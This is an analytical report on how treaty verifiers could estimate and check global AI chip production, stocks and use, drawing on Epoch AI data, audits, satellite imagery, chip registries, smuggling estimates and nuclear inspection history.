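The component method starts with what every finished AI chip of the kind discussed here needs: processor dies, HBM and time on an advanced packaging line. The scarcest of the three limits how many chips anyone can make.

The simplest example uses memory sales to put a ceiling on chip output. Epoch AI relies on Micron's estimates that the whole high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys 2.3 billion gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model, carries 288 gigabytes, so this would be enough for 8.1 million B300s before any packaging losses. It would also be enough for 29 million H100s, which carry 80 gigabytes each. The ceiling varies less when measured in computing power. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 8.1 million B300s come to about 20 million H100-equivalents, compared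 with 29 million if all the memory went into H100s.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for the end of each year: 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025. It assumes steady growth between those dates, which implies about 640,000 wafers in 2025. Analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 a month by the end of 2026.

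TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its three-nanometre processes in the last quarter of 2025. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 processor wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated 385,000 for the same quarter.

The table compares these supplies with Epoch AI's estimates of what the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. The last column shows how many more chips of the same kinds the remaining supply could have supported.

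| Component | Estimated supply in 2025 | Share the four designers used | Room for more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 87% | 15% |
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | 11% |
| Three- to five-nanometre wafers at TSMC | 3.4 million wafers | 10% | 900% |

The supplies of packaging and memory set useful upper limits on AI chip production because AI chips use nearly all of both. If the supply figures are right, the four designers could not have made 50% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, even if they had received all the memory and packaging. The supply of processor wafers is a less useful limit because most wafers go into phones and other products, so a designer could multiply its AI chip output several times without running out.

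The component that sets the tightest upper limit on chip output changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but 84 percent in the last, after TSMC expanded. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reached 97 percent in the last quarter. A verifier should now probably watch memory most closely, since Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*).

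High-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the four designers did not use may point to chips made elsewhere. Epoch AI could not assign about $2.65 billion of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024, or 36 percent, to any of the four. The unassigned share fell to 15 percent the next quarter. In between, the United States restricted HBM exports to China, and press reports described Chinese companies stockpiling memory before the deadline. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent these companies 7 million stacks in December. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 to $1.7 billion, so they would account for more than half of the unassigned memory.

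This is encouraging for a verifier, since the unassigned memory appeared in an estimate based entirely on records outside China. But Epoch AI already had the press reports to explain this gap. Without them, it could have come from spare stock at a supplier, purchases by a smaller designer or an error in the model. The gap shows that some memory went elsewhere, but not whether anyone used it to make chips.

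### Unfinished and unsold chips

To get from sales to production, a verifier has to allow for the change in the company's stock:

chips produced = chips sold + closing stock − opening stock + finished chips scrapped

Nvidia's $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026 consisted of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips account for 70 to 80 percent of the total, in line with their share of revenue. It values the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly still held at $3,480 each, or about $2.4 billion, and assigns the rest of the finished AI chip inventory to Blackwell. It also assumes that 70 percent of the unfinished chips had entered packaging and so used up memory, though it assumes 50 percent in a shorter analysis.

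One check supports the conversion from dollars to chips. Epoch AI calculated from Nvidia's write-down that the export ban had stranded 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which matches separate reports of the number. The check depends on the accuracy of those reports, but it suggests that the modelled cost of an H20 is about right. AMD's stock is much harder to interpret because it also contains large numbers of ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips account for 15 to 70 percent of it.

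The delay between finished wafers and sale is also uncertain. Epoch AI's main methodology assumes 10 weeks, its FAQ 12, and the shorter analysis 16. A difference of a few weeks can move many chips into a different quarter but far fewer into a different year, which is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more. For the same reason, a verifier would do better to check declared output for a year than for a quarter.

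### What auditors have checked

Revenue is good evidence partly because independent auditors test a listed company's annual accounts against contracts, deliveries and payments, though they usually give quarterly accounts only a lighter review. Executives often give other numbers that no auditor has checked on earnings calls, where they take questions from investors each quarter. These numbers are still useful because executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits, but they are weaker evidence than audited revenue.

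The TPU estimate uses both kinds. An auditor has examined Broadcom's total revenue for the year, but Broadcom's management defines what counts toward the $12.2 billion of AI revenue, and the 65 to 70 percent share comes from earnings calls.

Companies' unit counts can also be hard to interpret. Nvidia's chief executive has referred to 6 million Blackwell processors, which Epoch AI reads as 3 million chips because he was counting two dies in each. Amazon has said that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. Cambricon, a Chinese designer, stated in its annual report that it made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436, but these totals include small chips for other devices as well as AI accelerators.

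Auditors also check inventory. If it is a large part of the balance sheet, they normally watch the company count it, recount a sample themselves and test the recorded costs. When another firm, such as a packaging plant, holds the goods, auditors may rely on its written confirmation. These checks give fairly strong evidence that the recorded goods existed on the day of the count and that their total value is about right.

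Audited accounts are much weaker evidence about the number of chips. Auditors check for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a smaller error can still represent many chips. An error of 1 percent in Nvidia's $21.4 billion inventory would be $214 million, or about 61,000 H200s at Epoch AI's estimated cost. The published total also doesn't show how many of each model the company holds.

A stock count is even less useful for finding chips that the company never recorded. Auditors look especially for goods that are in the books but not in the warehouse, because companies that deceive investors usually exaggerate what they own. A chip verifier worries about the opposite, chips that are in a warehouse but not in the books. If the company keeps that warehouse secret, the auditor has no reason to visit it.

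Investors provide some protection against hidden output. A listed company wants to report high sales, and hiding a large number of chips would mean hiding the income from them. The company would also have to explain why it had paid for so many wafers and so much memory. This protection is weaker if a government pays the company for its silence, and mostly absent if the producer has no outside shareholders.

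### Shared sources

Critics can object that outside estimates often agree because they use the same sources. *Demand for Google's TPU chips accelerates, challenging NVIDIA's dominance*, a note from the technology research firm Omdia, put Google's TPUs for 2024 at $6 to $9 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $7 to $7.5 billion falls within that range, but both started from Broadcom's AI revenue. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of TPU numbers drew on work by another firm, TechInsights, which had also used Broadcom's revenue, along with memory sellers' revenue. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) builds on Epoch AI's own sales dataset, so it cannot confirm that dataset either.

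The objection applies to the component model too, because Epoch AI takes the model's chip counts from the same sales dataset. The 87 percent share of packaging comes from converting that revenue-based count into wafers, so it is not an independent estimate and can only test whether the count is physically possible. Epoch AI puts the chance that its estimated 2025 demand exceeds total supply at about zero for CoWoS and 5 percent for HBM.

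Some of the agreement between the estimates and Nvidia's own figures also comes from adjusting the model to fit those figures. In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The corrected model gave a higher total for H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had started. This was a sensible way to improve the estimate, but it means the match is no longer an independent test of the method.

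Simulation doesn't solve this problem. In its shorter component analysis, Epoch AI draws each uncertain input separately, which assumes their errors are unrelated. If one analyst supplied several inputs and erred in the same direction on all of them, the true uncertainty could be wider than the interval. The same error can also affect both methods. An inflated memory price would raise the estimated cost of a TPU and so lower the estimated number of TPUs, but it would also overstate the dollar value of the memory in each one. These errors would partly cancel out, so total memory use might look normal.

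The revenue and component methods depend on different companies' records, so one can still work when the other fails. Suppose Nvidia had left a fifth of its 2025 chips out of its accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM that year, so about $4.9 billion of it would be unaccounted for. The HBM that Epoch AI cannot assign to any of the four designers would rise from about $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, or 24 percent of the market. To hide this, Nvidia would need the memory makers to understate their sales as well. If Nvidia had hidden only a twentieth of its chips, the unassigned HBM would rise by about $1.2 billion, which would be much easier to mistake for ordinary error.

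The TPU estimate shows how the methods can disagree. Epoch AI's count implies that TPUs used 51,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan put Broadcom's use at 70,000. JP Morgan's figure may include chips for Meta, but Meta accounted for only about an eighth of Broadcom's accelerator revenue. At the same number of wafers per dollar, that would explain about 7,000 of the 19,000-wafer difference. If JP Morgan is right, Google may have received about a quarter more TPUs than the revenue suggests. That is within 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate, but an inspector would want to ask Broadcom about it.

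For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, an estimate based on packaging proved more accurate than one based mainly on data centres. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had 2 to 3 million of these chips, mainly by assuming that two large data centres held about half of them. Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million in 2025, which You et al. thought was too low. After Amazon disclosed its total of 1.4 million, Epoch AI put deliveries in 2025 at about 1.1 million, at the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range.

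## The case for counting chips in data centres

An AI chip needs a server, power and cooling to work. Verifiers can therefore count the chips in data centres to work out the minimum number that factories must have made. If a producer declares 1,000,000 chips of a new model and inspectors find 1,100,000 different ones in data centres, at least 100,000 are undeclared. The count would reveal this excess whether the producer lied about its yield, relabelled wafers or ran a secret factory, while factory inspectors would need a different check for each. The count would miss chips hidden in a warehouse, but those chips can't compute anything while they are there.

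A few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. One government could therefore learn about much of the world's stock from a few firms, which already keep lists of their servers for maintenance and accounting.

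### What providers disclose

Those lists are private, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish. The most direct evidence is a statement of how many chips a company or site has, such as Amazon's announcement about Trainium2. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large data centres also draws on Elon Musk's posts about xAI's two Colossus sites. Another source is a report by the developer Crusoe, which gave the power capacity and number of chips for Stargate Abilene, a Texas site for OpenAI and Oracle.

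Such statements are more like marketing than accounting, since a company competing for customers has a reason to choose the largest number it can defend. Their units can also be as unclear as those in Nvidia's count of Blackwell processors. When an industry source mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", Epoch AI usually takes this to mean 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. But a GB200 contains two B200s and an NVL72 server contains 72, so the phrase could also mean 100,000 chips or 3.6 million.

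Capital spending is better evidence because auditors examine the annual total. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power its computing equipment can use), including $26 billion for servers and networks. On that assumption, a company that spent $38 billion on new AI sites would have added about one gigawatt. But published totals also cover land, offices and, at Amazon, delivery warehouses, and companies may pay for chips months before switching them on.

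Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its separate estimates of chip ownership uses capital spending only for corrections. It starts with Nvidia's statements, repeated up to January 2026, that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among these customers, then adjusts the shares slightly where they disagree with the spending figures. For example, it raised Meta's share.

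Customer contracts are better evidence of who will use chips than of how many exist. Publicly listed providers report the value of work they have contracted but not yet delivered, and auditors check the year-end figure. Figures for newly announced deals come from press releases, which auditors do not check. Both kinds of figure may depend on data centres that do not exist yet, and the contract for a particular site is often secret.

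Data centres in the United States normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications give the number of generators and the power of each. A company has legal reasons to be accurate, but the permit describes a plan, and the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at their peak. Annual energy reports describe actual consumption. A site that used one terawatt-hour in a year drew 114 megawatts on average, so it must have had at least that much capacity. However, companies usually report one total for all their data centres, including ordinary cloud computing. Outside firms check many of these reports, but usually less thoroughly than they check companies' financial accounts.

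### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Even if a provider publishes nothing, a satellite can photograph its cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and Epoch AI considers the massive chillers that remove it hard to hide. Its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas turn this into a number of chips:

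IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers.

A hypothetical site has 50 chillers that can each remove 2.4 megawatts of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the site has 100 megawatts of IT power. If each chip is rated at 1,000 watts and the other two overheads multiply to 1.74, a figure Epoch AI uses for servers without Nvidia chips, the site holds about 57,500 chips.

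Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the invented site, that gives a range of 41,000 to 80,500 chips. The range assumes that the analyst has identified the chip correctly, but Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip model from what the owner was buying about one quarter before the site opened. If the chips are rated at 700 watts instead, the same 100 megawatts would support 82,100 of them.

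The estimates of cooling capacity have been fairly accurate in the few available tests. At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, close to the figure of about 212 implied by a permit. In Epoch AI's comparisons with other reference values, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Misidentifying the type of cooling can also make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

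Combining several sources gives a better estimate. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. An inspector with access to the electricity meter could narrow the range further, but would still need to know which chips were inside to work out how many there were.

The type of chip matters even more when a rule limits computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects these to reach 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. IT power would rise by two-thirds, while computing power would rise to 4.5 times its current level. An operator that replaced old chips with newer ones in the same building could therefore add a lot of computing power without changing much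 that a satellite can see.

Satellites also miss many sites. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. This is much higher than the 15 percent of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, probably because the database has grown and because measuring by computing power gives more weight to new, large sites. The database still lacks many sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard data centres are also hard to identify, since they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips without obvious fans outside.

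Analysts may read the same satellite image differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it privately. A treaty body would need a written procedure that both sides could repeat.

### Registries and location checks

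A registry like Shavit's directory can identify individual chips, which a satellite estimate cannot do. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a registry could also record where each chip is. The verifier can spot a duplicate if two providers claim the same serial number. If the factory recorded a number that no provider declares, the verifier knows which chip is missing and who bought it. Without further checks, though, the entries are only the owners' claims.

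Serial-number checks add physical evidence. An inspector can choose numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips, which exposes chips that the owner declared but no longer has. The inspector should also choose chips from the racks and look them up, to find any that nobody declared. Labels are easy to copy, so the inspector should also use attestation, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

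A check of this kind has already found a large gap. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued servers at the company's sites that held the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or been somewhere Nvidia did not look, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were diverted.

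A single visit also has limits because servers can be moved afterwards. Another order in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, for 2,400 chips, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends keeping costly site visits for high-risk exports. Inspectors could use video tours elsewhere, but these are easier to stage, and an owner might use AI to fake them.

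Location verification can show where a chip is between visits. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,000 kilometres. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is often enough to identify the country, but not the building.

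Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS reports that faking a GPS signal costs about $200. Delay-based checks are harder to fool, though a determined state could still try. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than the physical limit, so a verifier that assumes ordinary speeds may misjudge the location of a chip connected through a private fibre line. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

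These checks work only for chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar notes that they give little information about chips in shipping or storage. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes filling this gap with certified distributors, approved shipping companies, tagged shipments and digital waybills.

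Nvidia has begun to offer some of the necessary software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes a program that estimates a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers. Data-centre operators install the program themselves. It appears to be the same service that is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia says can keep an inventory of chips and use attestation to confirm that they are genuine. Attestation works on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, but not on the H100 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled to China in 2024.

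Nvidia describes the service as optional, so operators with something to hide can leave it off. This may change if the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, becomes law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, as of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

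### An account with 150,000 chips missing

An invented example shows how these records fit together. A producer makes 1,000,000 chips of a new model in its first year, so there is no opening stock. At the end of the year, the verifier collects the following figures:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 |
| In stock | −80,000 |
| In transit | −50,000 |
| Failed | −20,000 |
| Declared by cloud providers | −700,000 |
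| Unexplained | 150,000 |

Some of the 150,000 chips may belong to companies, universities or government laboratories that run their own servers and do not count as cloud providers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* assigns a significant minority of the world's AI computing power to "Other" owners and does not fully break down that group. Suppose the verifier checks purchase records and finds 60,000 chips with private owners.

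Timing can explain more of the gap. If the cloud providers closed their books a month before the producer did, their declarations would leave out chips that arrived in that last month. At a steady rate, the producer makes about 83,000 chips a month. Some of these would already appear in the table as stock or in transit, so suppose the verifier traces another 45,000 to late deliveries.

Double counting of leased chips has the opposite effect. If an AI company rents 40,000 chips from a cloud provider and both declare them, the 700,000 declared chips are really 660,000, and the true unexplained total is 190,000. Unless the verifier compares serial numbers, the double counting hides 40,000 missing chips. If neither declares the chips because each expects the other to, the gap will look too large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of who uses chips separately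 from estimates of who owns them, and a verifier would have to make the same distinction.

Even careful analysts can count chips twice. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to its world total (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

After these corrections, 150,000 + 40,000 − 60,000 − 45,000 = 85,000 chips in the example are still unaccounted for. Someone may have diverted all of them, or some may have ordinary explanations that the verifier has not found. Inspectors should also retest the 20,000 chips reported as failed, as they would scrapped dies at a factory.

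This assumes that the production figure is accurate. If it were an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.2, true production could be anywhere from 833,000 to 1,200,000 chips. The gap of 150,000 could then be as large as 350,000, or the verifier could have accounted for 17,000 more chips than the factory made. This kind of balance needs a production figure from a factory count or audited shipment records.

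### Estimates of smuggled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It simulates two smuggling routes. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers in other countries. In the other, they set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips and send some of them to China. Many of the inputs, such as order sizes, come from news reports.

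CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable. They suggest that the median is plausible but do little to narrow the range.

Epoch AI updated the estimate in April 2026 using two methods. The first started with reported cases of diverted or missing chips, which totalled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that computing power came from a single case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

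The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers obtained without a reseller, which gives 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

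The biggest uncertainty in the first estimate is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25 percent of it, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. The estimate is eight times as high if they detect 10 percent as it is if they detect 80 percent.

The table compares these figures with a projection by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. The intervals come from Epoch AI's own comparison.

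| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

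These estimates share sources too. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI borrowed much of its reseller method from CNAS, and all three depend on many of the same news reports.

Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the price per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. However, some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips, and two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons.

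Searches for individual chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases and 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly and searched just six months of Chinese government records. The cases confirm that smuggling continued but are not much help in estimating how many chips were smuggled in total.

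A world chip balance would probably miss smuggling at the scale Epoch AI estimates. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than the 5 percent that the Oracle mistake added. But those chips would make up about a third of China's computing power. A verifier looking for them would do better to follow serial numbers through the countries and companies where chips have disappeared.

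### Providers beyond the regulator's reach

Like the chain of custody, a data-centre count works best in co-operative countries. Cloud providers elsewhere may disclose almost nothing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China's AI computing capacity as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and information about the rest is scarce. Its chart also leaves out China's planned expansion.

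Other governments can supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered the country. Records of such shipments can show how many chips reached a provider that refuses to answer questions, but they do not cover chips made in the provider's own country.

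For domestic chips, outsiders can still use satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing power equal to 81,000 H100s. If the usual uncertainty factor of 1.4 also applied to the computing power, the range would be about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents. A declaration of 30,000 there would look false, while one of 70,000 would be consistent with the estimate. This check would not cover smaller sites that analysts had not found.

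## The case against relying on chip totals

Even if factory audits, outside estimates and data-centre counts all work reasonably well at establishing how many chips exist, a critic can still object to resting an agreement on the result. Output from undeclared factories never enters the records that auditors see. Nobody has counted the chips made before monitoring began. And a correct total still does not show what anyone is doing with the chips. Partial access makes the first two problems worse, because the inspected party helps decide what goes into the count.

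### What nuclear inspectors missed

The best evidence on undeclared sites comes from about fifty years of nuclear inspections, which Mauricio Baker reviews in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. No state is known to have removed a large quantity of nuclear material from a declared site without inspectors noticing, but none is known to have tried. Iraq came close after invading Kuwait, when it planned to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but it gave up when bombing destroyed other equipment the plan required. This record may show that inspections deter cheating, or only that states with something to hide found it easier to use undeclared sites.

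It was easier to build a site and not declare it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons in secret facilities while inspectors were responsible for checking their declared ones, and the inspections did not reveal the secret sites. Part of Iraq's programme ran in buildings next to declared facilities, and the outside world discovered how far it had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. None of the four countries obtained a weapon, but the inspections of declared sites did little to stop them.

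Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider rights from the late 1990s. Baker finds only one known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under it, in Iran. Inspectors there took samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, which is encouraging but is only a single case.

Wider rights also help only if inspectors know where to go. Baker identifies four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and its ordinary procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it looked there. In Iraq, inspectors were using exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the war. Most of this evidence comes from states without the Additional Protocol, so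 it may understate what inspectors could now find on their own. It still suggests that chip auditors could find no problems at any declared factory and not know that an undeclared one existed.

### How far the comparison holds

A chip factory would probably be harder to hide than a nuclear site. Its machines would have to come from the few suppliers described earlier, which would notice the order. Baker notes that uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are more widely spread.

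The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon. A secret nuclear site can therefore matter even if it produces very little, whereas a secret chip factory would have to produce thousands of chips. About 250 wafers could yield that many, but even a line that small needs every type of machine in the process. The factory therefore does not shrink in proportion to the violation, which helps the verifier.

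In other ways, chips are harder to check than uranium. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. An inspector who reaches a suspected packaging plant after its owner has emptied it may find no evidence of how many chips it made.

The lack of known secret chip factories will also be weaker evidence that none exist than the lack of known secret bombs. Baker argues that few successful nuclear programmes are likely to have stayed hidden, partly because states want weapons for deterrence and prestige and so have reasons to reveal them. A government with a secret stock of AI chips may gain more by keeping it hidden.

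Having only a few suppliers offers less protection against a country that makes its own machines and memory, because no foreign seller would notice it equipping an undeclared plant. Packaging is probably easier to hide than wafer production because it does not need the most advanced lithography machines. Iraq's use of neighbouring buildings is a relevant precedent, since an undeclared hall beside a declared factory could share its power supply, deliveries and staff.

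The possibility of undeclared factories is therefore a weak objection to counting frontier chips made through TSMC's international supply chain. It is a much stronger objection if the chips come from a closed national industry, or if even a few thousand cruder chips would matter under the agreement.

### Chips that already exist

The opening stock is a problem even if no secret factory exists. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million chips to any owner, which gives an idea of the problem's size. Suppose a country declares 2 million existing chips and inspectors can check that figure only to within 10 percent, leaving as many as 200,000 chips in doubt. If they count the next year's production of 200,000 chips to within 1 percent, they add at most 2,000 to that doubt, so spending more on the factory audit would hardly make the total more accurate.

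Chips hidden before monitoring begins also leave no gap in the chip balance. The hypothetical country in the earlier example declared 500,000 chips at the start of the year and should have had 710,000 at the end. Suppose it really had 600,000 and moved 100,000 to a secret warehouse before monitoring began. If inspectors find the expected 710,000 at the end of the year, the balance is zero, and it will be zero every year until someone finds the warehouse, because the hidden chips are missing from both the expected total and the inspectors' count.

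When nuclear inspectors first checked North Korea's declared material, they found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed, as Baker recounts. This shows that a verifier can sometimes work out what happened before inspections began. But those inspectors could examine nuclear material and facilities, while a chip verifier would depend mostly on old records.

Baker and colleagues accept that existing chips are a challenge for any system that follows chips from the factory to destruction, but suggest that verifiers could still work out where many of them are and who owns them. For chips from TSMC, a verifier could compare old foundry records with designers' sales records and data centres' inventories. This would work less well for chips that passed through several resellers, and hardly at all in a closed national supply chain.

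The number of doubtful chips stays at 200,000, so they will make up a shrinking share of the country's total computing power as it installs newer chips. If they are H100s, they have only as much computing power as 80,000 B300s. However, Baker and colleagues expect developers to need less computing power over time to reach a given level of AI capability. A hidden stock of old chips may therefore become able to train systems that it could not train when the agreement began, even as it falls further behind the frontier.

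### What a correct total leaves out

Even if these problems were solved and a country had exactly the 1 million chips it declares, a developer there could train a forbidden model on 5,000 of them over several months. That is half a percent of the country's chips, and every entry in the chip balance would still be correct.

How useful a chip total is depends on the rule being checked. If an agreement caps production, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, the total is what the parties have promised to limit. But many other proposed rules concern AI models. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a frontier model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before deploying the model widely. A chip count can show who has enough computing power to be covered by that rule, but not whether they ran the tests.

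*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a technical design, lists sample rules that would require developers to report their AI systems, get approval before deploying them, and keep their models' written reasoning readable to monitors. The rules would also ban some uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. The draft argues that even figures for the total computation behind a model, or for the split between training models and running them, are too coarse to expose secret AI development. It calls for evidence that can identify every forward pass, meaning each run of an input through a model.

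### Checking how chips are used

One alternative to counting chips is to account for the time they spend working. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its declared work accounts for 6.5 million, the other 700,000, equivalent to about 970 chips running all month, could be idle time or undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, so that a verifier could tell which. The verifier would also rerun samples of the declared work to check that the operator had described it correctly.

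Such measurements have a margin of error that can conceal a small violation, and they are harder to interpret when the operator is dishonest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their training runs.

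Network taps collect more detailed evidence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a design in which taps record the data passing between servers and send the verifier only hashes, the digital fingerprints described earlier, while the operator keeps the data itself. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer system cut off from outside networks. This system checks the data against the rules and releases only the answer that both sides agreed it could give.

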